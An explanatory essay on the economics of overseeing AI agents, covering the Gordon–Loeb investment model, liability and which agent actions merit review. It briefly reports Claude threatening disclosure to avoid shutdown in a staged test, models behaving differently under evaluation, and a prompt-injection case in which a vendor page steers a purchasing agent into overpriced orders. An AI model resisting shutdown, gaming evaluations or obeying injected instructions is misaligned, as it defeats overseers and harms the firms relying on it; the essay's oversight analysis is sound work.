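# How Much Firms Will Spend on Overseeing AI Agents, and Where They Will Spend Too Little

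## What overseeing an agent involves and who bears the cost of failure

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, without a person approving each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, connected to other software that acts on its output. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and handle purchasing. Because an agent can delete the wrong files or pay the wrong supplier, a company that uses one has to decide how much to spend on checking, limiting and correcting it. Since the early 2000s, economists have studied how much a firm should spend on protecting its computer systems, and much of their reasoning applies to agents.

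Oversight covers everything a firm pays for to prevent, detect, stop or undo an agent's harmful actions. Two kinds of company pay for it. The developer builds the model the agent runs on, and the deployer uses the agent in its own business. If a bank's agent runs on Anthropic's Claude, the bank is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. Often another company turns the model into a finished product, a role that the European Union's AI Act treats separately. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of that law, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that the developer has the technical expertise, while the companies further down the chain know what job the agent does and where. Some risks appear only once a model is connected to particular tools and data, so the developer cannot finish making an agent safe before selling it, and the deployer has to pay for some of the oversight whatever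 the developer does.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agent products, draws this contrast. To be included, a product had to work with little human involvement, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of tools without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague requests. Of these abilities, the power to change things matters most for a firm's losses. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a 2026 paper on persistent autonomous AI, lists harms it can cause, including leaked private data, overwritten files and unauthorised decisions.

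That same power makes agents worth having. In an example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a language model can explain an investment strategy, but an agent can place the trades, faster and more cheaply than a human operator. The agent's freedom depends on how the firm configures it, and every approval step adds back some human time. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) observe in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that, in the extreme case, checking the work takes longer than doing it would have, and the firm gains nothing by delegating. A firm therefore pays for the checks themselves and also loses some of the agent's speed.

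Gardhouse and colleagues recount a small trial that shows both the benefits and the risks of delegating work to an agent. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked, and ended the month at a loss. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved greatly. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because Anthropic changed the models and the oversight together, the trial cannot show how much the oversight contributed, but it does show that safeguards that seem adequate with one group of users may fail with another.

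### What a firm can buy

The expected loss from a failure is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. Oversight can reduce the probability or the damage, and most kinds mainly reduce one of them.

| Kind of oversight | What the firm pays for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Trial runs, including hostile ones, before the agent touches live systems | Lowers the chance of harm |
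| Limits on permissions | Restricting the files, accounts and sums of money within the agent's reach | Mainly lowers the size of harm, and rules out some failures altogether |
| Automated monitoring | Software that checks the agent's actions | Lowers the chance if it blocks an action, the size if it raises an alarm afterwards |
| Human review | Staff who approve actions or inspect finished work | Lowers the chance if they approve beforehand, the size if they inspect afterwards |
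| Logs | Records of what the agent did and on whose authority | Neither directly; they speed up detection and repair and help to prevent a repeat |
| Stopping and undoing | Off-switches, backups, payments that the firm can reverse | Lowers the size of harm |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) puts the most emphasis on permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want firms to give an agent only the access its task requires, and to use agents only for low-risk work. They describe an imaginary company that, for convenience, gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of that access, and can then rewrite contracts and approve payments. The company's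 logs attribute the fraud to a trusted agent, which delays its discovery. Narrower permissions would not have kept the attacker out of the tool, but they would have given the attacker far less access to the company's systems.

Tests can mislead because models may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate also warns. Deployers cannot rely much on published tests either. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products they examined. Developers may run tests they do not publish, but a deployer choosing between products cannot see those results.

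A firm can repair the damage from some of an agent's actions but not others. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, for example, but it can't recall a customer list that has become public. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for grading agents, has separate items for control and recovery. A firm meets the control item if risky actions wait for a person's approval or cannot do serious harm. The recovery item covers whether the firm can reverse or make good what the agent has done. The checklist gives control the higher severity rating, which makes sense for irreversible actions.

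### Who pays when an agent fails

The vending machine's losses fell on the business that ran it, but when customer data leaks, much of the damage falls on the customers. Private loss is the part of the damage that the firm bears, including any fines and compensation it pays. External loss is the part that others bear and the firm never pays for.

An invented wholesaler uses an agent to email documents to customers. Without oversight, the agent has a 10% chance each year of sending a file of customers' bank details to the wrong people. That mistake would cost $1 million in total, with the wholesaler losing $300,000 to repairs, lost orders and a fine, and customers losing $700,000 to fraud that they never recover. The wholesaler can spend $10,000 a year on an automated filter that cuts the chance to 5%, or $40,000 a year on a clerk to approve every attachment, which cuts it to 1%.

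| Yearly figures | Cost of oversight | Expected private loss | Expected external loss | Total for the firm | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter | $10,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Clerk | $40,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 | $43,000 | $50,000 |

The filter is the cheapest option for the wholesaler, but the clerk is cheapest once costs to customers are included. A firm underinvests when it spends less on oversight than would minimise the total cost to itself and everyone else. A wholesaler that buys the filter therefore underinvests, and so does one that buys nothing, but for different reasons.

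The wholesaler with the filter saves $18,000 a year compared with hiring the clerk, but its customers' expected losses are $28,000 higher. The filter is the better choice for the wholesaler, which already has the figures right, so better information about the agent would not change its decision. A rule that made it pay its customers' losses would change the decision, because it would then bear the costs in the last column of the table.

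The wholesaler that buys no oversight wastes $5,000 of its own money a year. Its manager may never have seen the agent misfire and so put the yearly chance of a leak at 2%. At that rate the expected private loss is only $6,000, and a $10,000 filter looks like a bad purchase. Good evidence on how often such agents fail would correct this mistake. Liability might not persuade the manager to hire the clerk, who costs $40,000. Even if the manager expected to pay the full $1 million for a leak, a 2% chance of that comes to only $20,000.

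A firm can have both faults, and a small budget doesn't show which it has, or whether it has either. If the agent's chance of a leak were 1% to begin with, a filter that halved it would cost $10,000 and save everyone together $5,000, so the wholesaler would be right not to buy it. Real firms also choose among many levels of spending. The Gordon–Loeb model, the best-known economic model of security investment, represents these levels with a curve.

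### Why an agent is harder to discipline than an employee

Firms delegated work to people they could not watch long before software could do any of it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, using "agent" in its older sense of anyone who acts for somebody else. The worker knows more than the employer about how the work is going, and may want something different from it. Pay can solve part of the problem without any monitoring. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of material, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a flat wage, which is zero in this simple model, the miner does not work hard and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the larger find, is enough to make the miner work hard and raises the owner's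 expected profit to about $1,433.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines the traditional means of controlling human agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and finds that none transfers easily to AI agents. Bonuses appeal to self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. A developer might build some in, but an agent that valued its own money would have a reason to put it ahead of its user's, which is the conflict the bonus was supposed to resolve. Incentives also address motivation, but agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer-service agent misstates the refund policy in an unfamiliar case.

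Dismissal and fines also deter an AI agent only if its design gives those penalties some weight. A firm can still replace a bad agent, as it would a faulty machine, though Kolt notes that switching one off may be expensive where the business depends on it. Threats may even make an agent behave worse. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails, some of which revealed a plan to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information unless the company cancelled the shutdown. This staged experiment does not show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, but it counts against assuming that an agent under threat will behave as a worried employee would.

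Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to a problem employers know from contracts. No contract covers every situation, and no developer can write a reward for an AI system that does, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is pursuing. People fill the gaps in a contract with shared norms, but how to build agents that do the same remains an open problem. Hadfield and Koh also give a reason why agents might need less oversight. Most people dislike work, whereas developers could in principle design agents that never shirk, and firms would then not need to monitor them for shirking. But they add that agents whose workings are opaque may be harder to control than people. The vending machine case suggests that this difficulty matters more than the reduced need to check for shirking, because that agent lost money even while it was busy stocking, pricing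 and selling.

Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about incentives. They argue that because developers train agents to maximise an objective, the economist's picture of a calculating agent may fit software better than it fits people, and that a designer can steer such an agent by restricting the possible outcomes or changing the rewards. Firms already restrict outcomes through permission limits. On changing rewards, Rauba and colleagues list research questions but offer no working scheme, and they concede that custom reward signals in training have not stopped agents from developing goals of self-preservation.

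Because pay and punishment work less well on agents, a firm has to rely more on monitoring, which is also difficult. Agents work at a speed and scale that make them expensive to monitor, and Kolt adds that the quality of a business decision may be hard to judge even for someone who watched it being made. A firm can use other AI systems to monitor agents, but those systems can fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only finds problems, and somebody still has to act on them. Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because developers can build them to keep a detailed record of everything they do. Kolt also proposes identifiers that show when an agent is involved in a transaction, and wider access for outside auditors.

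The law has more influence over companies than over their agents, because companies respond to money even if agents do not. Kolt would place liability on the companies best able to prevent the harm and to pay for it. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company answerable for its actions, or treating agents somewhat like corporations, with their own assets that a court could seize. They also raise the possibility of licensing agents that work in fields such as law or finance. Except where an agent is treated like a corporation, the penalty for its failure falls on a firm, and that penalty makes the agent safer only if the firm spends more, or more wisely, on oversight.

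## A model of how much a firm should spend in total

The wholesaler with the email agent had three options, but most firms can spend almost any sum on oversight and have to decide where to stop. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where a firm protecting information such as a customer list should stop, and noted that their model could guide the protection of other assets. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the model to budgets for controlling what AI agents do. Its best-known result is that a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. That limit rests on an assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and some kinds of agent oversight do not fit it.

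### Vulnerability, loss and the last dollar

The vulnerability, v, is the yearly chance of a serious failure if the firm adds nothing to its present safeguards. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes it as the chance of a breach "under current conditions". The loss, L, is what a failure would cost the firm itself, excluding losses to others, so vL is the firm's expected yearly loss. In the original model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L already allows for the chance that nobody attacks. The definition of v used here is simpler for agents, which can fail without an attacker.

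The firm spends z dollars a year on extra oversight, and the failure function S(z, v) gives the chance of failure that remains. Gordon and Loeb place three conditions on this function:

- An agent that cannot fail to begin with stays that way: S(z, 0) = 0.
- Spending nothing leaves the chance where it was: S(0, v) = v.
- Each extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money the firm can bring the chance as close to zero as it likes, though never all the way.

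The firm's total cost is its remaining expected loss plus its spending on oversight, or S(z, v)·L + z. Each extra dollar of oversight saves less than the one before, so the total is lowest when one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, −S_z(z, v)·L = 1, where S_z is the change in the chance of failure per extra dollar. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing. Otherwise it should stop while some risk remains, because removing the rest would cost more than it saves.

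This reasoning assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average loss. Such a firm would be equally willing to accept a certain loss of $50,000 or an even chance of losing $100,000. Gordon and Loeb thought this assumption reasonable for most security decisions, but they excluded catastrophic losses, which a firm would pay more than the average loss to avoid.

To get numbers out of the model, a firm needs a particular failure function. Gordon and Loeb studied two families:

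| Family | Failure function | Effect of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Power | S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1 | Each halving of the chance costs more than the last |
| Exponential | S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0 | Each halving of the chance costs the same |

The constants α and β determine how much spending on oversight reduces the chance of failure. In the power family with β = 1, if the first $100,000 halves that chance, halving it again takes another $200,000.

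### Where the 37% limit comes from

For a given vulnerability, the exponential function can be written as S = v·exp(−kz), where exp(−kz) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −kz. The constant k is the fraction of the remaining risk that each dollar removes. The firm's total cost is then vL·exp(−kz) + z, and one more dollar saves kvL·exp(−kz). Setting that saving equal to one dollar gives the best budget:

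z* = ln(kvL)/k

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity kvL, or x for short, is the amount that the first dollar saves. If x is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. Above 1, dividing the best budget by the expected loss gives the share of that loss the firm should spend:

z*/(vL) = ln(x)/x

This share is zero at x = 1. Its slope is (1 − ln x)/x², so the share rises until x reaches e, where the first dollar spent saves about $2.72, and falls afterwards. At the peak it equals 1/e, or about 36.8%. The share is low when oversight is weak, because few dollars are worth spending, and also when oversight is very effective, because a small budget removes most of the risk and leaves little for further spending to reduce.

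The power family has a lower ceiling for any given β. Gordon and Loeb show that spending cannot exceed a share (β/(β + 1))^(β+1) of the expected loss, which is 25% when β = 1 and approaches 1/e as β grows. Even in the exponential family, 37% is a maximum, and a firm that treats it as a target will usually overspend. A firm that spent 37% of the damage from an actual failure would spend far too much, because that damage is usually many times larger than the expected loss.

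### Why the most vulnerable system may get no money

In Gordon and Loeb's version of the exponential family, k depends on the vulnerability v, with k = α·ln(1/v). As v approaches 1, k approaches zero, and a dollar of security achieves almost nothing. In their example, α is 0.00001 and the loss is $400,000. For a system with a 40% chance of failure, halving that chance would cost about $76,000, and the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by $1.47. For a system with a 90% chance, halving it would cost about $658,000, and the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by only 38 cents. The firm should therefore spend something on the 40% system and nothing on the 90% one, although the second has more than twice the expected loss. In this example, spending is worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between about 10% and 70%.

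Gordon and Loeb illustrate the point with a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many people know about the sale that watching a few of them would hardly reduce the chance of a leak. An agent that reads instructions from thousands of outside websites might be as hard to protect.

This result is not general, however. If k is the same at every level of vulnerability, the best budget ln(kvL)/k always rises with v. The best budget also always rises with v in the power family. Lelarge's *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) proves that spending never falls with vulnerability if an extra dollar lowers the chance of failure by more in a more vulnerable system. A firm would have to measure the effect of oversight to know whether its agent meets that condition. The firm could also give the agent a narrower job or not use it, which the model leaves out.

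### A worked example

A hypothetical firm faces a 12% chance each year (v) of a serious agent failure that would cost it $5 million (L), so its expected loss is $600,000 a year. Each additional $100,000 of oversight halves the remaining chance, so k = ln(2)/100,000, or about 0.00000693. The first dollar spent on oversight reduces the expected loss by kvL, or about $4.16.

| Yearly spending | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total cost | Saved by the next dollar |
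|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $4.16 |
| $100,000 | 6% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $2.08 |
| $205,600 | 2.9% | $144,300 | $349,900 | $1.00 |
| $300,000 | 1.5% | $75,000 | $375,000 | $0.52 |
| $400,000 | 0.75% | $37,500 | $437,500 | $0.26 |

The best budget is ln(4.16)/k, or about $205,600, which is 34% of the expected loss. It leaves a 2.9% chance of failure. Oversight and the remaining risk together cost the firm $349,900 a year, so the agent is worth using only if it earns more than that.

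Total cost changes little near the best budget. Spending anywhere from $150,000 to $270,000 raises the firm's total cost by at most $12,500 a year above the minimum, but the chance of failure falls from 4.2% at the low end to 1.8% at the high end. The manager's choice within that range therefore has little effect on profit, but it matters much more to outsiders who would share in the damage.

### The dispute over the limit

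Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for their two families and left open whether it held for every function that met their conditions. It does not. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, pointed out that enough money can remove some threats completely, and built a function to match:

S = v(1 − z/b)^m for z below b, and zero from b upwards

Here b is the price of removing the threat and m determines how fast the returns to spending diminish. Willemson showed that the largest share of expected loss worth spending is ((m − 1)/m)^(m−1). With m just above 2, this is almost 50%. The function reaches zero, which violates the original conditions, but Willemson could, without changing the best budget, replace its far end with a tail that never reaches zero.

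In the worked example, suppose the firm could eliminate its 12% risk for $600,000, with m at 2. It should spend $300,000, half its expected loss, which would bring the risk down to 3%. Returns diminish more slowly when m is smaller, and when m is close to 1, each dollar reduces the risk by nearly as much as the one before. If spending reduced the risk at an even rate and $590,000 removed it entirely, each dollar would cut the expected loss by slightly more than a dollar, so the firm should spend all $590,000. Willemson had to drop only the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which he saw no reason to keep, to allow values of m between 1 and 2 and therefore optimal spending that approaches 100% of the expected loss.

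Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit the repair to independent work by Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and by Lelarge. The limit holds whenever the failure function is log-convex, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The original condition requires only that each dollar remove a smaller amount of risk than the one before. Willemson's function meets the original condition but is not log-convex, because the last dollars before b remove a growing fraction of the remaining risk.

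In Lelarge's proof, R is the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. The last dollar spent saves one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/R of the remaining risk. Under log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the expected loss before any spending was at least R·exp(z/R). The budget is therefore at most a fraction (z/R)·exp(−z/R) of that initial loss, and this fraction is never larger than 1/e.

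Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. If each safeguard multiplies the chance of failure by some factor, independently of the others, a firm that buys the best-value safeguards first gets a smaller proportional reduction from each later dollar. (The argument lets the firm buy part of a safeguard, so that risk falls smoothly with spending.) The pattern still holds when safeguards overlap, as two monitors built on the same model do, because the second removes even less of the risk than it would alone. But it can break when safeguards depend on each other. For example, an alarm may be nearly useless until the firm also pays someone to respond to it, and then the money for the response removes more risk than the money for the alarm did.

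Log-convexity is sufficient for the limit but not necessary, although Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, describe it as necessary. For example, a function that never justifies spending more than 25% could depart slightly from log-convexity and still stay under the 37% limit. Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes any real system, and the same doubt applies to his own counterexamples.

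### When the agent does more

An agent can go from hundreds of actions a day to thousands without the firm hiring anyone. The effect on the best oversight budget depends on whether oversight costs grow too.

Suppose the firm in the worked example doubles the agent's workload, which doubles its expected loss to $1.2 million. If the oversight consists of permission limits or other measures that cost the same at any volume, the firm should spend another $100,000 to halve the remaining loss once more. Its budget rises to $305,600 but falls from 34% to 25% of the expected loss. If the oversight consists of work on every action, each halving now costs $200,000. The firm should then double its budget to $411,200, still 34% of the expected loss, and accept twice as much remaining risk.

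If a firm's caseload grows but its reviewing staff doesn't, its losses can grow much faster than the caseload. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented scenario in which 1% of an agent's attempted actions are unsafe and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. Reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see. At 300 cases a day, they check everything and stop 85% of the unsafe actions. At 1,644 cases, they can check only about a third and stop 31%. The caseload grows about fivefold, but the expected yearly loss grows 25-fold, from $32,850 to $827,820. To keep the loss within the scenario's limit of $300,000 at the higher caseload, the firm would need capacity for 1,451 reviews a day.

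The best level of spending can also exceed the 37% limit in Srivastava's scenario. Reviewers pick cases at random, so every review saves the same $1.70 on average (1% × 85% × $200). The firm should therefore review every case if a review costs less than $1.70, and none if it costs more. At $1.60 a review, it would spend 80% of its expected loss of $2 a case. Returns diminish only if the firm can tell which cases are riskier and check those first.

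Firms also choose their workload, which the original model leaves out. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that jointly chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. In the model, wider use raises both the chance of a breach and the damage from one, and more capable systems do more damage because firms give them broader access. For a scope of use a, capability θ and severity of loss λ, the best security budget is a(√(λθ) − 1), or zero if λθ is below 1. Spending therefore rises in proportion to use. For any fixed scope, Choi's breach function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's power family with β = 1, so the budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

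Choi's main result is that where potential losses are large, a more capable AI system can lead a firm to reduce the scope of its AI use, because the extra risk outweighs the extra output. Choi does not claim that this result always holds. It depends on the link between capability and access, which narrow permissions can weaken or remove.

### When a little oversight achieves nothing

Under Gordon and Loeb's conditions, even the first dollar reduces the risk. They defend this by assuming that the firm already has some security staff and equipment and is only adding to them. A firm using its first agent may have nothing to add to, and may have to connect the agent to a monitoring system, write rules for it and train somebody to read the alerts before its spending prevents any failures.

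Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that a fixed cost F raises the best share by F/(vL), and that if F is large enough, the firm should spend nothing. In the worked example, oversight reduces the firm's total cost by $250,100, so that is the largest fixed cost it should pay.

| Set-up cost | Best total budget | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $205,600 | 34% |
| $100,000 | $305,600 | 51% |
| $200,000 | $405,600 | 68% |
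| More than $250,100 | $0 | 0% |

Krutilla and colleagues report the same pattern from research on non-convex failure functions. Spending can exceed 37% of expected losses, and the best budget can jump as vulnerability changes.

A mid-sized budget can be worse than either a large one or none. If set-up costs $200,000, a firm that followed the smooth model and spent $205,600 would have only $5,600 left for oversight that works. Its total cost would be about $782,800, compared with $600,000 if it spent nothing and $549,900 if it spent $405,600. Such a firm gains nothing by starting small and should either pay for a working system or spend nothing.

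### When attackers respond

Some agent failures are accidents, such as misreading a refund policy. Others come from attackers, who can try again or move on to an easier target. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant and acknowledge that this leaves out how attackers react.

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. Each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, and a success brings a gain of G. The attacker gives up once s falls to 1 − exp(−c/G), because even the first attempt is no longer worth its cost. As the firm's spending rises from a low level, the attacker at first tries harder, then eases off, and finally stops. They call the amount the firm must spend to reach that point the price of deterrence.

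The worked example changes a good deal if its 12% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a break-in is worth $1 million to the attacker and each attempt costs $10,000. Against an undefended firm, the attacker makes about 20 attempts and has a 92% chance of getting in. If the firm spends $205,600, the chance per attempt falls to 2.9%, but the attacker makes about 37 attempts and still gets in 66% of the time. If the firm spends $359,200, the chance per attempt falls to 1% and the attacker stops. Spending $359,200 would use up 60% of the $600,000 loss the firm would calculate if it ignored the attacker's response, but only 8% of the $4.6 million it would expect to lose without any defence.

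Ebel and Mitra prove that the best decision in their model is always to deter the attacker completely, to spend an intermediate amount, or to spend nothing. A small change in vulnerability can move a firm abruptly from one to another. They find that the best budget is generally well above the one Gordon and Loeb's model gives. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds the same three possibilities when a defender can invest separately in discovering problems and repairing them. It adds that better response can reduce the harm even if attacks succeed just as often.

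A firm has to spend more on deterrence as attacks become cheaper. If an attempt cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the firm would have to spend about $690,800 to make attacking unprofitable. Choi cites an espionage campaign disclosed in 2025 in which a manipulated AI agent automated major stages of the attack, which suggests that attacks may be getting cheaper. The calculation applies only to attackers who want money, not to accidents, and the firm has to guess what a break-in is worth to those attackers.

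### When the firm does not know what oversight achieves

A firm can estimate L from repair bills and lost orders. Estimating k is harder, because serious failures are rare and the firm would have to know how many its oversight prevented. The firm in the worked example could therefore be wrong to believe that spending $100,000 on oversight halves the chance of failure.

| True cost of halving the chance | Best budget | Chance of failure at that budget | Extra cost of spending $205,600 |
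|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $152,800 | 1.4% | $15,400 |
| $100,000 | $205,600 | 2.9% | $0 |
| $200,000 | $211,200 | 5.8% | Under $100 |
| $400,000 | $22,500 | 11.5% | $26,200 |

The mistake changes the best budget surprisingly little. When each halving of the risk costs twice as much, each dollar removes a smaller share of the risk, but there is more risk left to remove, and the two effects almost cancel out. Across the first three rows, the best budget changes by less than 40%, while the chance of failure at that budget quadruples. The fact that a firm spends a sensible amount is therefore poor evidence that its agent is safe.

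If oversight is much weaker than the firm believes, the budget is wrong too. Once each halving costs more than about $415,900, the firm should buy none. To guard against this, Srivastava proposes giving a safeguard credit only for what a live test has demonstrated. The firm plants unsafe actions among the real ones and counts how many the safeguard catches. It then credits the safeguard with the design figure or the lower end of the test's statistical range, whichever is lower. Under this rule, reviewers who are supposed to catch 85% of unsafe actions would have to catch 19 out of 19 planted actions before the firm could rely on the full 85%. Such tests measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, but provide little evidence of how well they catch kinds nobody foresaw.

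### Spending over several years, and waiting to learn

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, as if the firm bought all its oversight afresh each year. Krutilla and colleagues instead treat security as an asset that wears out gradually, like a machine. The firm should then add to the asset until the last dollar saves r + δ dollars a year, where r is the return the firm could earn on its money elsewhere and δ is the fraction of the asset that wears out each year. Gordon and Loeb's rule is the case where r + δ = 1.

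If the firm in the worked example could earn 10% elsewhere and its oversight lost 30% of its value each year, it should build up $337,800 worth of oversight, then spend $101,300 a year replacing what is lost. Its chance of failure would fall to 1.2%, for about half the yearly spending in the original example. How far this applies to agents depends on how long their oversight stays useful. A trained reviewer or a well-designed set of permissions may last for years, but test results go out of date when the developer changes the model. Srivastava gives no credit for control tests more than 180 days old, though that cutoff is a policy choice rather than a measured figure.

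A longer horizon also lets the firm wait. Suppose it thinks a monitoring product is equally likely to work as in the worked example or to do nothing. Each dollar then has half its former expected value, so the best budget falls by $100,000, the amount that halves losses when the product works, to $105,600. The expected total cost is $549,900. If the firm could find out first, it would spend $205,600 on a product that worked and nothing on one that didn't, for an average total cost of $474,900. The difference of about $75,000 a year is the expected value of perfect information, and no test of the product can be worth more than that. Srivastava uses this figure only as an upper bound and values each trial by what it could reveal.

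Waiting costs money because the agent may fail in the meantime. If the firm runs the agent for six months without extra oversight and then learns whether the product works, it pays about $25,000 more in the first half of the year than it would have with the $105,600 budget. It saves about $37,500 in the second half, so waiting comes out slightly ahead. But watching the agent will not tell the firm whether the product works, because the product is not installed and there is a 94% chance that no serious failure will happen in six months. The firm does better to buy the product at the smaller budget, test it with planted failures, and then expand or cancel it, which costs $25,000 less than waiting if the firm can cancel. Waiting is therefore most valuable for purchases that are hard to reverse, such as rebuilding a payment system around one supplier's controls.

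The firm can also pay for oversight now and give the agent authority later. Srivastava describes a shadow mode, in which a refund agent decides what it would do but issues no refunds. The firm learns how often the agent errs while risking almost nothing, but it gives up the agent's earnings meanwhile. However, Srivastava does not allow evidence gathered under close supervision to justify looser supervision, so a trial in which staff approve every refund cannot show how the agent would perform alone.

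### Which conclusions survive

In all these cases, a risk-neutral firm should never spend more than the loss it would expect with no extra oversight, because it would be better off spending nothing. If attackers respond to the firm's oversight, that expected loss must include losses from the attacks an undefended agent would attract. The 37% limit is less dependable, being a reasonable check on a budget made up of many small safeguards that work separately, but not when the firm faces large set-up costs, uses random human review or could deter attackers.

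The rule about the last dollar still identifies the best budget among similar ones. Where costs or attackers' behaviour make the best budget change abruptly, the firm also has to compare that budget's total cost with the total cost of spending nothing and of a complete system. Gordon and Loeb note that when several assets share a budget, their model can guide the total but not the amount for each. A firm that has settled on $205,600 therefore still has to decide which of its agent's actions to spend it on.

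## Which agent actions are worth checking

A purchasing agent might read a hundred documents, draft a few emails and make one payment in an hour. A firm that checked every action equally would spend most of its oversight budget checking the reading. A firm gets more for its money by comparing the cost of each kind of check with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the damage it would do, q the chance that a check catches the error in time, and c the cost of the check. On average a check prevents a loss of p × d × q, so the firm should check when

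p·d·q > c

Suppose a firm's reviewers cost $2 a check and catch 85% of errors. The figures for this purchasing agent are invented:

| Action | Chance of error | Damage | Loss a check prevents | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a catalogue | 5% | $10 | $0.43 | No |
| Reorder usual supplies | 1% | $150 | $1.28 | No |
| Pay a new supplier | 0.5% | $8,000 | $34.00 | Yes |
| Delete old records | 0.1% | $50,000 | $42.50 | Yes |

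Deletions are the most worth checking, although the agent errs in them least often. It errs most often in summaries, which are not worth checking. Permission limits can also replace checks. If the firm capped payments to new suppliers at $400, checking such a payment would prevent only $1.70 of loss and would no longer pay for itself.

A firm with a fixed budget can rank its checks by the loss each prevents per dollar and pay for them in that order until the money runs out. If the last check it can afford still prevents much more loss than it costs, the budget is too small.

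An agent can also apply the rule itself by deciding when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that, if the person is always right, an agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 1 − c/d, where c is the cost of asking and d is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the cut-off is 75%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for the person being wrong, which lowers the cut-off. In the same example, it falls to 70% if the person is right 95% of the time.

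An agent can follow this rule only if it can accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, none of them among the strongest now available, on records of human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases and recorded when the model asked for help. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano switched at 91%. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons.

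GPT-5-mini decided correctly whether to ask 65% of the time. Telling it what a mistake would cost and letting it reason for longer raised that to 87%. Another small model, trained on worked calculations, decided correctly almost 100% of the time when the prompt stated the model's accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. A firm can therefore teach an agent the arithmetic fairly easily, but the firm has to measure the agent's error rate itself.

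### When an unchecked error spreads

The threshold rule applies to each action separately, but one error can cause many others. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without approval. A vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

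Their model of this problem gives the cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews and c is the cost of a review. The expected harm from one unreviewed action, h, already combines the chance of error with the damage. The constant β measures how much that harm grows as errors pass through other unreviewed actions. With c = $2, h = $0.80 and β = 1.5, the costs are:

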